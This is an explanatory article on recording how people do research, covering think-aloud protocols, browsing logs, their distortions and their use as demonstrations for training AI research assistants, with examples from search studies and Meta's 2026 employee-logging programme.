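# Recording how people do research: what the traces reveal, what they distort, and their use in training AI research assistants

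## What a research trace is and the ways it can mislead

A research trace is a time-ordered record of what a person says or does while working on a question. It may be an audio recording of someone talking through a problem, a list of the searches they typed and the pages they opened, or a combination of these with their notes. Psychologists collect traces to study thinking, and search engine companies collect them to see how people use their products. AI developers now want them too, to train programs that look things up and write answers.

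A finished answer leaves out most of the work behind it, such as the query that returned nothing useful, the page that looked wrong, and the moment when the person decided they knew enough. A trace records some of this work. How much it records, and how much the recording changed the work, depend on the method.

### One search, four records

Suppose a woman about to fly to Australia has heard that she needs malaria tablets and searches the web to check. Her question comes from a database of questions that patients had sent to an online doctor service. In *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, Eysenbach and Köhler (2002) drew on that database and gave eight or nine questions to each of 17 people in a laboratory in Heidelberg. The search below is invented. It lasts a little over a minute, and an investigator could record it in any of four ways.

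| What she does | Thinking aloud | Explaining each step | Interview afterwards | Browsing log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types a query | "Malaria… Australia…" | "I used two words to get a broad set of results." | (not mentioned) | 10:02:11, query: malaria australia |
| Opens a shop's page and leaves it | "Tablets, tablets… no, they're selling them." | "A shop has a reason to recommend its own products." | "I looked at one or two sites." | 10:02:19, shop page; 10:02:41, back to results |
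| Opens a health department's page and stops | "No malaria there. Good." | "I trust this page because it is official." | "I always go to official sources." | 10:02:50, department page; 10:03:27, window closed |

*Thinking aloud* means saying whatever comes to mind during a task, without describing or explaining it to anyone. According to *What Is Going Through Your Mind*, people are usually told to report everything that passes through their minds and not to interpret or analyse it. Because the woman speaks while she works, this is a *concurrent report*, and it records her suspicion of the shop as she has it. It still leaves things out. If she skipped an advertisement at the top of the results out of habit, she probably had no thought about it to voice.

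*Explaining* means giving reasons for one's steps, or descriptions of them, because someone has asked. Explanations read well, in whole sentences that each contain a "because", and a developer might like a model to produce text like this. But the woman may have had no reason in mind when she clicked, in which case she has to work one out. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, which set out the main theory of when such reports can be trusted, Ericsson and Simon (1980) point out that for many activities people may not have direct access to their motives, or any access at all. Once she has said that she trusts official pages, she also has a new incentive to look for an official page.

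The interview yields a *retrospective report*, given after the task from memory or while watching a recording. The questions cannot disturb the search if she did not know they were coming, but her answers depend on what she noticed and still remembers. In Heidelberg, the researchers went back through the answers with 12 of the participants and asked where each answer had come from. The participants could name the site, or the organisation behind it, for only 18 of 86 answers. They could say what sort of body ran the site, such as a government agency, a company or a private person, for only 20. The sites had disclosed this every time, but the participants had paid no attention to it. A statement such as "I always go to official sources" therefore seems to be weak evidence about any particular search.

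A *browsing log* is an automatic record of queries, clicks, page visits and their times. Eysenbach and Köhler used software that logged every address, which let them report details no participant would have remembered. Participants made 280 queries, only 35% of them longer than one term, and stayed a median of 37 seconds on each website. But a log doesn't record people's reasons or beliefs. *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard example of a missing reason: a person who leaves a results page without clicking may have found nothing, or may have read the answer on the results page itself. As for beliefs, one elderly participant in Heidelberg thought the ten results on the first page were the only ones. In a log, that person would look the same as someone who knew about the second page but didn't bother to open it.

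### From introspection to verbal records

Distrust of what people report about their own thinking is much older than the web. The philosopher Auguste Comte objected in 1830 that a thinker cannot divide in two, one half reasoning while the other half watches. Psychologists in the later nineteenth century nevertheless built a laboratory science largely on introspection, the observation of one's own current or very recent mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes two of their answers to Comte. William James recommended looking back at a thought immediately after it ended, which avoids interfering with the thought but relies on memory. Wilhelm Wundt conceded that attention disturbs many mental processes, so he limited direct observation to simple ones, such as seeing a colour, and used highly trained observers. It is uncertain how many practice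 trials he required of them. The figure comes from the historian Edwin Boring, but *Verbal reports in psychological investigations* gives it as 10,000 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as 50,000.

Trained observers still disagreed. Their best-known dispute was over "imageless thought", whether a person can think without any mental picture or sensation, and nobody found a way to settle it. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, objected that introspective psychologists blamed failed replications on the observer's poor training, whereas physicists and chemists would suspect the apparatus or the materials. If every failure can be explained away like this, researchers cannot use failures to correct the method. Watson wanted psychology to drop consciousness and study how behaviour responds to stimuli. Over the next two decades introspective work moved to the margins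 of the field, though it never stopped entirely.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought verbal records back for a use that behaviourism could not supply, which was to test computer programs as models of how people solve problems. They were writing such programs, among them the General Problem Solver. Two programs can reach the same answer by different routes, so a person's final answer cannot show which program is the better model, but a transcript of the person talking while solving the problem sometimes can. As Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, researchers had to code the transcripts by hand, which was laborious, and the classic studies often had only one or a few participants.

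The revival also changed the standing of the reports. Wundt's observers were supposed to be observing their minds. Ericsson and Simon treat speech as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like a response time or an eye movement, with no special authority about what went on inside. For example, if an interviewer asks the traveller whether she checked who ran the site, she could say yes for many reasons without having checked. But if she names the department unprompted and the log shows that she visited its page, it is much harder to think of an explanation other than that she checked.

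### Why AI developers want the process

A *demonstration* is a trace that serves as an example for a model to imitate. The simplest way to use one is *behaviour cloning*: training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the record holds up to that point. The developer cuts the traveller's search into pairs. In one of them, the situation is her question, her query, the list of results and the text of the shop's page, and the next action is "go back to the results". The model assigns a probability to each action it could take in that situation, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make her actual choice more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum

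L = −Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the action she took at step t and hₜ is everything on record before it. If the model at first gives "go back" a probability of 0.2, that step adds about 1.61 to the sum; once the probability has risen to 0.8, the step adds only 0.22. Afterwards the model can search by itself. It picks an action, the browser returns a page, the page joins the history, and the model picks again.

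That formula rewards the model for matching the demonstrator, whether or not the action was sensible or the answer true. Habits, slips and remarks made for the investigator's benefit count as much as skill. If the developer trains the model to predict the woman's spoken words too, it will also learn to produce *reasoning text*, which is writing in the form of thinking that comes before an action or an answer. This text will sound like her thinking aloud or like her explaining, depending on which recording the developer used.

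A developer could train a model on finished answers alone, but an answer such as "No, you don't need tablets" doesn't show what to type, which page to leave or when to stop. A model may also produce the right answer from memory or by luck. Process records supply a target at every step, and when a model works in visible steps, a supervisor can check those steps for the error when the answer is wrong. OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to use a text-based browser partly from human demonstrations, is an early example.

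The demand now extends well beyond research tasks. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks because, it said, its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings had trained any model.

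### Four faults

*Reactivity* occurs when the method of recording changes how, or how well, a person does a task. The traveller may read more slowly with a microphone in front of her, or look at one more site than she would have at home. The usual test is a *silent control*, a comparison group that does the same task without talking. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran one with 24 students on four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no reliable difference on anagrams and visual puzzles. The effect varies by task, and it would be rash to guess what it is for a web search. The Heidelberg study had no silent control, because all participants were to think aloud, with one or two observers sitting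 behind them. Eysenbach and Köhler worried that participants felt hurried and checked sources less than usual. Dumais and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people in a laboratory put in extra time to please the investigator.

*Veridicality* is how closely a report matches the thinking it describes. A report can fail by omission, as when the traveller leaves out the advertisement she skipped, or by invention, as when she says she chose the page for its official status although the tidy layout caught her eye. Russo and colleagues regard invention as usually the more serious, since the analyst will count the invented thought along with the real ones. One contrast in the Heidelberg results is not proof of invention, because it is mostly between what some people said and what other people did. Members of focus groups said that they judged a health site mainly by its source, while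 none of the 17 people in the laboratory tried to find out who stood behind a site, but only six of those 17 had been in the focus groups.

*Sampling* faults come from unusual people or unusual questions. The Heidelberg volunteers answered newspaper advertisements for people who had already looked up health information online, and three of them were nurses. Their question about malaria in Australia was an *assigned task*, set by the investigator, whereas the person who first sent it to the doctor service had an *own task*, something they wanted to know anyway. Eysenbach and Köhler accept that people with something at stake might take more care over sources. Gaps within one person's record can also skew the sample, because people seem unlikely to pause logging at random moments. Toohey reports that after more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30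 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

*Conversion* faults arise when something is lost or added as a record becomes training data. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people thinking aloud while they tried to make 24 out of four given numbers, and used software to transcribe the speech. When given silence, the software tends to write stock phrases such as "Thank you." The researchers knew this and filtered those transcripts out, but a developer who didn't know would train a model on words nobody spoke. The filtering removed 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because they lacked relevant speech, which biases the remaining data towards people who talk readily. In the traveller's case, the most likely fault is that an editor tidies the record. If the editor deletes the visit to the shop as a false start, the demonstration runs straight from the query to the right page, and a model trained on it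 gets no example of someone backing out of a bad one.

A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the traveller, with the microphone on, mutters "I'd better see who runs this" and opens the site's "about us" page. Her words match her thought and the log confirms the visit, so the report is veridical. But she might never have opened that page at home and in silence, in which case the trace is reactive. Checking her words against the log would not reveal this; researchers would need to compare her search with those of people who searched without talking. If software had instead run unnoticed on her own computer, it would not have changed her search, but she might wrongly claim the next day that she had checked the source.

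How much the extra visit matters depends on what the trace is for. The visit introduces an error if the trace is used as evidence of how travellers check health claims. But it may be an improvement on her normal habits, so a developer might want to keep it when using the trace to train a research assistant, as long as nobody then claims the model learned how people ordinarily search.

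## Choosing the people, the questions and the setting

Anyone recording research has to decide whose work to record, where the questions come from, where people will search and what their pay depends on. Any of these decisions can change how people search. The evidence is best for the effect of where the questions come from, because one study had the same people look up both things they were told to find and things they wanted to know.

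### Assigned tasks and own tasks compared

Russell and Grimes (2007), in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, analysed searches that their employer, Google, had collected with a partner company in the autumn of 2005. The panel of 401 participants was balanced to resemble American internet users. They were paid to work at home over two weeks, whenever it suited them. They knew that a program was recording their searches, but not that Google was running the study. The program showed one task at a time in a window beside the browser and logged every query and page visit between clicks on "Begin task" and "Completed task".

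Assigned tasks came with the details filled in. In one, participants had to imagine they had just moved house and find the street address of the nearest Stop N Shop grocery store, given a zip code. For tasks of their own, the program prompted them to think of something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about". Before starting, they wrote down what they would search for and what they hoped to do with it.

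The researchers discarded corrupted sessions. They also dropped every task about news, because people who switched to a specialised news search behaved very differently from everyone else. That left 399 sessions on people's own tasks and 1,188 on assigned tasks, or about one and three per person. Since the same people did both, differences between the two sets are unlikely to come from who was searching.

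| Per session | Own tasks | Assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Median time | 182 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Mean number of distinct queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Sessions with no related follow-up query | 78% | 62% |
| Sessions with more than two related follow-up queries | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Mean uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

A related follow-up query shares at least one word with the first query without repeating it. On their own tasks, people typed less and stayed longer. They tended to run one search, open a result, press the back button until they returned to the list of results, and open another. The median number of distinct queries was one for both kinds of task, so the higher mean for assigned tasks comes from a minority of sessions in which people reworded the query repeatedly.

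The difference in time is far too large to be due to chance (t = 10.7, on the logarithm of session length). The test treated every session as if it came from a different person. Comparing each person with themselves would have made better use of the design, but would probably have led to the same conclusion. The age of the data is a bigger problem. Nearly half of the participants had connections slower than 384 kilobits per second, and people can now find many answers on the results page itself. It would be unwise to apply the 2005 figures to searches today, though the direction of the differences may well be the same.

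### Does wanting the answer explain the difference?

Russell and Grimes inspected session logs by hand and concluded that people were more engaged when the question was their own. Someone with no interest in an assigned topic might accept any plausible answer, even in a test that pays well, while someone who wants the best answer will keep returning to the results to look for a better one.

This explanation fits the longer sessions and the heavy use of the back button better than it fits the queries. If indifferent people settle for the first plausible answer, they should need fewer queries, but they typed more. Russell and Grimes suggest that people typed fewer queries when pursuing their own goals because those goals were clearer in their minds, or because they couldn't think of other ways to word them.

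But the goals people wrote down for themselves were looser than the assigned ones. A typical one was "find a leather jacket", whereas an assigned task asked for a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200. A loose goal gives the searcher fewer words to try and a less definite point at which to stop, and they may only work out what would count as success by looking at jackets. That alone could produce few queries and a lot of browsing, even in someone with no personal interest in the item.

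The kinds of search also differed, since the participants' own tasks were all general web searches, while the assigned tasks left in the analysis were searches for local information, a product or an image. Among the assigned tasks alone, mean times ranged from 132 seconds for images to 178 for local information, so the kind of search seems to have an effect of its own. The product searches were closest to the participants' own tasks in number of queries.

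So the study shows that the two sources of questions yield different sessions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from wanting the answer. An investigator could find out by giving one person's own question, word for word, to somebody else. The wording and the kind of search would be the same, and the two people would differ mainly in interest and prior knowledge. Other studies have this problem too. Researchers at the University of North Carolina (UNC), who collect the search tasks used in published experiments, note that a finding may hold for one set of tasks without anyone knowing which others it extends to.

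Even when participants in this study chose their own tasks, the tasks were somewhat artificial, because participants had to come up with a question on the spot. Questions prompted by a sick child or a broken boiler rarely come up just when a researcher asks for one. The alternative is to wait for them, as He and Yilmaz did by logging participants' everyday searching and browsing for five days. The participants marked which task each part of the log belonged to, which is hard for anyone else to do. Russell, Tang and Kellar labelled 700 web sessions by hand for *Task Behaviors During Web Search*, then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. The searchers' labels were the most accurate. Outside observers and automatic classifiers had great difficulty telling where one task ended and the next began, or what the person wanted.

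### What a model would copy from assigned sessions

If a model trained by behaviour cloning on the assigned sessions alone reproduces their averages, it will enter about 35% more distinct queries per session than people do on their own questions, and go back about half as often.

The effect is sharper if we set aside the first query, which every search needs. The own-task sessions then have, on average, 0.36 further queries and 3.08 uses of the back button, against 0.83 and 1.5 in the assigned sessions. Counting only these two moves, the share that are new queries is

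- own tasks: 0.36 / (0.36 + 3.08) ≈ 10%
- assigned tasks: 0.83 / (0.83 + 1.5) ≈ 36%

The model would therefore tend to reword its query at points where a person with their own question would go back and try another result. This prediction is rough because it is based on averages over whole sessions, whereas a trained model also responds to what is on the page. The model would probably also stop too early. The assigned sessions lasted about half as long, and most of their questions had a clear finishing point. These sessions contain few examples of someone deciding they know enough, or realising halfway through that they want something slightly different.

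How much this matters depends on the questions the model will receive. Every question put to an assistant is assigned in the sense that someone else types it. If users want the address of the nearest grocery store, the sessions with assigned tasks are good examples, and further browsing would waste time. But many users will type something closer to "find a leather jacket" and expect the assistant to look around as patiently as they would have themselves.

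### Being watched and being paid

Russell and Grimes's results can't show what recording or payment does to a search. All the participants were paid and knew about the recording, so any effect is present in both columns of the table. A test would need searches by people who didn't know anyone was watching, which raises a problem of consent. Researchers could ask people to donate browsing history that their computers had stored before they heard of the study, or to agree to logging on some days of the month without being told which.

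Observation might make people hurry or take extra trouble, as the previous section noted, but embarrassment is easier to predict. A historian hired by a developer as an expert may not want anyone to see her look up a date she thinks she should know. If she relies on memory, or checks the date on her phone, the trace will show an expert stating a date without checking it. A model trained on many such traces would learn to skip the check too.

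How people are paid can affect how fast they work. Someone paid a fixed sum per task earns 46% less per hour if each task takes 287 seconds instead of 154. Hourly pay removes that penalty but gives people a reason to work more slowly.

Some time-tracking programs add an activity score, usually based on how much of the time the worker is using the keyboard or mouse. Suppose the score is the percentage of seconds with any input in a ten-minute interval. A researcher who sits still for eight minutes to read a difficult report, then types for two, can score at most 20%. Another who skims a dozen pages, scrolling most of the time, might score 80% and understand less. Workers who know a low score could cost them money have good reason to choose short pages or fidget with the mouse, and in the log this will look like part of how they do research.

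People who produce data for AI companies often have little job security. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* recalls that automated systems closely monitored Facebook's content moderators, who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week. It adds that data labellers and people who rate models' output work under similar surveillance. Developers also hire contractors to demonstrate tasks, as OpenAI did for WebGPT. Contractors with little job security would have good reason to stick to safe queries, which would leave the model with few dead ends to learn from.

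### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta took a different approach in April 2026 with the Model Capability Initiative, the logging programme mentioned in the previous section. The software ran on the computers of employees in the United States, logging keystrokes and clicks and taking occasional screenshots. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes a memo telling staff that they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work". The programme therefore recorded people doing their real tasks in their usual setting. An employer assigns much of that work, but its results usually matter more to the person doing it than the answer to a test question does.

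Meta also promised not to use the data in performance assessments. Employees who believed this had less reason to look busy. But employees had other reasons to be wary, since the company was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work".

Meta said publicly that the programme was meant to teach models to use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. At a staff meeting on 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg gave a more ambitious reason, saying that AI "learns from watching really smart people do things" (quoted from a recording in Harvey, 2026, *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*). According to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*, he added that Meta's employees are, on average, significantly more intelligent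 than the people available through contractors. This is not a very strong argument for recording employees instead of contractors. A developer can test contractors and hire only the best, so the average of the pool matters little, and general intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at a particular task.

The two purposes are compatible but require different records. Almost anyone can demonstrate how to use a dropdown menu, but to teach a model how a senior engineer decides what to do next, the record must include the code, documents and messages the engineer was reading.

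How much of this material Meta collected is in dispute. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that the software drew on more than 200 apps and websites, a figure that Meta confirmed. A spokesperson said that the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens showed. But Meta acknowledged in guidance to staff that the software would capture emails and chat messages that colleagues abroad sent to American employees. One employee analysed the log files and reported that the software also recorded web addresses, copied text and changes to code, enough for "a complete behavioral model" of office work. Others replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't discuss the specific claims. If she was right, the programme was collecting research traces on a very large scale, although it had no record of what people were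 thinking.

These reports show how parts of people's work could drop out of the record, though none measures whether employees worked differently once the recording began. Platformer reports that when staff worried about the tracking of Gmail, Bosworth replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Anyone who applied this advice to other personal uses would have kept many of the questions they cared about most, such as those about their health or money, out of the record. But the advice may not have had much effect. The News International's *Meta pauses employee activity monitoring after ‘high-priority security’ incident* (2026) quotes an employee who had looked at tax and medical information on a work computer and believed that many thousands of others had too.

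The half-hour pauses and the exemptions that Meta granted in June, after the staff petition, left further gaps in the recordings. Bosworth had at first ruled out any opt-out. Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration papers and card details, and RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* reports that they also complained about battery life and internet usage. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes the pauses as being for sensitive tasks. If people used them that way, the missing half-hours differ systematically from the recorded ones. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the memo announcing the exemptions gave no criteria for them, so an outsider would have trouble working out whose work was missing.

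Stan (2026), *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reports that Meta halted the whole programme on 22 June because anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites a security notice that put the exposure at 45,000 database tables, some of which held private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed any of it improperly. Business Standard reports that by mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, the programme was still suspended and Meta had not explained whether the recordings had been used to train any model. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. That would be fairer to staff, but it would limit the record to people who don't mind being watched,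 and there may be fewer of them after the exposure.

The law also limited whose work Meta could record. A Yale law professor told Reuters that no US federal law limits worker surveillance. Another academic said that European law would probably prohibit a programme like this, and that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. An employer that records staff only where it may do so freely will get a mostly American sample.

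Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports that OpenAI took a different approach and asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with confidential material removed. People presumably made these files without expecting them to be used for AI training, so collecting them later can't have changed how they worked. But the files are finished products and show little of the work that led to them.

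### Which choices suit which purpose

Assigned tasks suit studies that test a search engine feature or compare how different people handle the same problem, because everyone faces the same question. Russell and Grimes recommend adding participants' own tasks whenever the aim is to understand a whole search session.

An investigator who wants to describe how people ordinarily search should log participants for several days as they pursue their own questions on their own computers, and ask them to label the log soon afterwards. Participants should come from the population the study is about. A flat payment is safer than a payment per search, since it gives nobody a reason to search more or faster.

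A developer training a research assistant has a harder choice, because the demonstrators need to know the subject, while the questions should come from the kind of people who will use the assistant. A reasonable approach is to collect real questions, including vague ones, and give them to skilled searchers along with each asker's reason for asking. Hourly pay, without an activity score, gives demonstrators time to read slowly, and the developer can check the quality of the answers separately. Recording each demonstrator on a few of their own questions is also useful for comparison. If they go back to the search results half as often when working on other people's questions, the developer will know that the main set of demonstrations contains too little of that behavior.

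Teaching a model to operate menus requires much less. Volunteers can demonstrate that on test accounts that contain nobody's email.

With each trace, the collector should note who set the question, what the pay depended on, what the person knew about the recording and whether they could pause it. Nobody will be able to work these out from the log later.

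## Getting people to think aloud and coding what they say

Once people have a question and somewhere to work on it, the investigator has to get them to talk without changing what they do. The usual procedure comes from a theory about which thoughts people can put into words and how much extra thinking doing so takes.

### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon's 1980 theory begins with short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to. It has room for perhaps four familiar items, and new items push out old ones. Long-term memory holds far more but takes longer to search. People can report what is in short-term memory directly, but they have to retrieve or work out anything else first.

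Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold the 7, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765 in short-term memory at different moments, and could say any of these aloud. But most adults who add 3 and 4 already know the answer is 7, so they have no intermediate step to report. Longer procedures also speed up with practice as their steps drop out of short-term memory, which is why people tend not to report habitual steps, such as skipping an advertisement.

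The theory sorts speech into three levels by the extra processing it needs:

- **Level 1** is saying thoughts that are already in words, such as the wording of a query that a searcher is trying out in her head.
- **Level 2** is finding words for something held in another form. She may picture a number in a blue box near the bottom of a page, and have to describe it.
- **Level 3** is speech that requires her to select, infer or come up with something new. Giving reasons is the usual case. Reporting only one kind of thought also belongs here: in some driving experiments people had to mention every hazard they noticed, so they had to keep checking their thoughts against the request.

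Thinking aloud, in the strict sense, covers only Levels 1 and 2.

The theory's main prediction follows from its assumption that each thought arises from what is in short-term memory just before it. Saying a thought that is already in words adds nothing to short-term memory, so it should change neither the order of thoughts nor their speed. Describing an image takes time, but the searcher is still attending to the same image, so her next thought should be the same, only later. Asking her for a reason, however, brings new material into short-term memory, and her next thought may start from that.

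Having a listener adds to the effect. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) points out that people who explain themselves have to unpack compressed thoughts, clarify what they are referring to and check that they are making sense. This pushes them towards orderly methods that are easy to describe. A searcher who would normally jump between four open tabs might go through them from left to right.

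Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs, suggest that looking for reasons improves performance more than talking does. Gagné and Smith found in 1962 that people who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did better on a harder one afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found the same reduction in moves among people who had to think of reasons but not say them. Asking people to explain their moves can therefore make them work better than they normally would.

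The theory has weaknesses. Talking can interrupt the silent repetition that keeps partial results in memory, which may be why it made students worse at mental addition. The claim that Level 2 speech only slows people down is also disputed. The meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues broadly supports the theory, but Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, cite an experiment in which talking lowered people's success on spatial problems, though not on verbal ones. They also note that Ericsson and Simon explicitly exclude feelings from the thoughts they consider. This omission matters for web research, where vague unease about a page may make someone leave it.

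### Running a session

*The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994), a practical handbook, warns that small mistakes in the procedure can make a recording almost useless. It recommends a quiet room, a comfortable chair and a glass of water, since talking for an hour is tiring. It also recommends telling participants who will hear the recording, because people often know a tidier method than the one they use and may switch to it if they think a boss or colleague will listen.

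The investigator should sit behind the participant and out of sight, because seeing the investigator encourages participants to explain themselves. Even a silent observer can affect performance. In another Tower of Hanoi study, people did better on the practice puzzle when the experimenter was in the room, whether or not they had been told to give reasons. Software can replace the observer, but then nobody will notice when a participant starts explaining instead of thinking aloud.

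The instruction should be short, and the investigator should read it from a sheet so that everyone hears the same words. One version in the handbook asks people to "try to say everything that goes through your mind". Van Someren and colleagues advise against "Tell me what you think", which sounds like a request for an opinion and may make people hold back ideas that merely occurred to them. It also helps to ask professionals to work as they would on an ordinary day.

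Participants next practice thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon's *Protocol Analysis* (revised edition, 1993) supplies both an instruction and practice tasks. Hertzum and Holmegaard copied the instruction and had participants multiply 11 by 12, count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals, and take a pen apart and put it back together. Three of these four tasks are almost identical to the book's. The multiplication mostly gives practice in voicing words and numbers, while counting windows makes people describe a mental picture. For a study of web research, it would be sensible to add a short search on an unrelated topic.

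If a participant says "I'm now going to use the method I usually use for multiplication" during practice, the investigator should stop them and repeat the instruction. Good practice speech sounds more like the fragments Ericsson and Simon give for 24 × 36, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". Most people talk quite automatically after between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. Van Someren and colleagues suggest giving up on anyone who still finds it hard after that, which again favours people who talk readily.

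During the task, the investigator speaks only when the participant has gone quiet, and says only "keep talking". Hertzum and Holmegaard waited for 30 seconds of silence, while Wurgaft and colleagues had software check the sound level every 20 seconds. Both intervals suit puzzles better than web research, where a long silence often means the participant is reading. A reminder in the middle of a difficult paragraph may do more harm than good.

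People can instead read in silence and report their thoughts at fixed points. In the studies reviewed in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026), readers said what they were thinking after every sentence. Frequent stops capture thoughts while they are fresh but interrupt the reading. For web research, stopping after each page would interrupt less but rely more on memory.

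The table gives some invented prompts for a web search.

| Moment | Avoid | Likely effect | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | "Talk me through how you choose your sources." | She presents a method, then follows it | "Say everything that goes through your mind as you search." |
| After a long silence | "What are you hoping to find here?" | She settles on a goal she may not have had | "Keep talking." |
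| She leaves a page quickly | "Why did you leave?" | She works out a reason, and has one ready next time | Say nothing |
| She overlooks the author's name | "Did you see who wrote this?" | She starts checking authors | Say nothing |
| After the search | "Do you usually check the date?" | She describes good practice in general | "What do you remember about the second page you opened?" |

Researchers differ on what an investigator may ask while someone is thinking aloud. Van den Broek's group encouraged quiet children with "what are you thinking now?", which they regarded as neutral, but avoided "can you explain that?" because it might steer the answer. Investigators who test websites and consumer products often ask about feelings, opinions and reasons while people work, and call this thinking aloud too. Anyone judging existing recordings should therefore ask for the instructions participants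 were given and the investigator's side of the audio.

Van Someren and colleagues warn that an expert's tidy explanation may have no connection with what makes the expert good at the job, and is likely to skip the parts that nobody understands well. A developer might still prefer explanations as training material because they are clearer, but van Someren and colleagues were not persuaded by a similar argument from people building expert systems, programs designed to reproduce a specialist's judgement. They recommend telling experts that natural speech matters more than comprehensible speech, because the investigator can clear up a puzzling remark later but can't recover a thought that the expert never voiced.

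### From a recording to codes

Van Someren and colleagues estimate that transcribing a recording takes about ten times as long as the session. Speech recognition now does most of the transcription, but someone still has to decide what to keep. The handbook advises keeping everything, including pauses, false starts, interruptions and anything the investigator said. An offhand remark about the weather may show that the person was stuck.

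Next, the researcher splits the transcript into segments, usually at the pauses between phrases. People tend to agree on the boundaries if they listen to the recording, but less so if they have only the text. Several segments may form an episode, such as all the remarks someone makes while deciding between two sources.

Researchers then label each segment or episode using a coding scheme, a list of categories with examples of the wording that belongs in each. The categories should come from a theory of the task. For example, a theory that people guess a number and test it requires a category for guesses, with examples such as "could it be 20?". Van den Broek's scheme for reading includes categories for repeating a sentence, linking it to earlier text, explaining it from background knowledge, predicting what comes next and commenting on one's own understanding.

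Coding can reveal differences that don't show up in test scores. In the studies van den Broek reviews, some struggling readers mostly repeated or paraphrased the text, while others drew freely on what they knew and often got it wrong. The two groups did equally badly on later tests of recall and comprehension, but benefited from different kinds of teaching.

Anything a coding scheme leaves out will not appear in the results. Coders also introduce errors. If someone flounders for ten minutes and then says "the answer is 15", a coder may label it a guess, but label the same words a conclusion if they came from a methodical person. Van Someren and colleagues suggest using coders with no stake in the outcome and, where possible, shuffling the fragments so that coders can't see what came before.

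To find out whether a scheme is clear enough, two people code the same material separately. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders mark which of 100 segments express doubt about a source. Each marks ten, but they pick only five of the same ones. They agree on those five and on 85 segments that neither marked, which makes 90%. But two people who each marked ten segments at random would agree on about 82%, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

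κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.90 and chance agreement of 0.82, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Van Someren and colleagues consider a scheme reliable only if kappa is at least 0.70. In their larger example, they report a kappa of 0.72 from 81 matches in 98 segments, but the matches in their table add up to 78, which gives 0.67, below their threshold.

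### A worked case: 640 people playing the Game of 24

Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and 60 more to play silently as controls. After two practice problems, each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. They earned $6.35 plus ten cents for every problem they solved. After each problem they rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and the program prompted those who gave a low rating to say more.

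This produced 6,400 recordings, of which 4,947 were usable. Most of the rest contained no relevant speech. The researchers also dropped 174 recordings from people who had at least half of their recordings already excluded, 22 from a problem that repeated a practice problem, and 17 with corrupted audio. The final set came from 541 people.

The researchers treated each attempt as a search and turned its transcript into a graph. Each point is a set of numbers still available, and each line is an arithmetic step from one set to another. In an invented attempt that starts with 3, 5, 6 and 9, for example, adding 3 and 5 would be a line from that set to the set 6, 8 and 9.

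| Words | What goes into the graph |
|---|---|
| "Nine minus five, four." | A line from {3, 5, 6, 9} to {3, 4, 6} |
| "Times six, twenty-four. Oh no, the three." | A line to {3, 24}, where this branch ends |
| "Can I get eight times three?" | A subgoal: a line drawn backwards from {24} to {3, 8} |
| "Three and five, eight." | A new branch from {3, 5, 6, 9} to {6, 8, 9} |
| "Nine minus six, three. Yes." | A line to {3, 8}, which completes the route to 24 |

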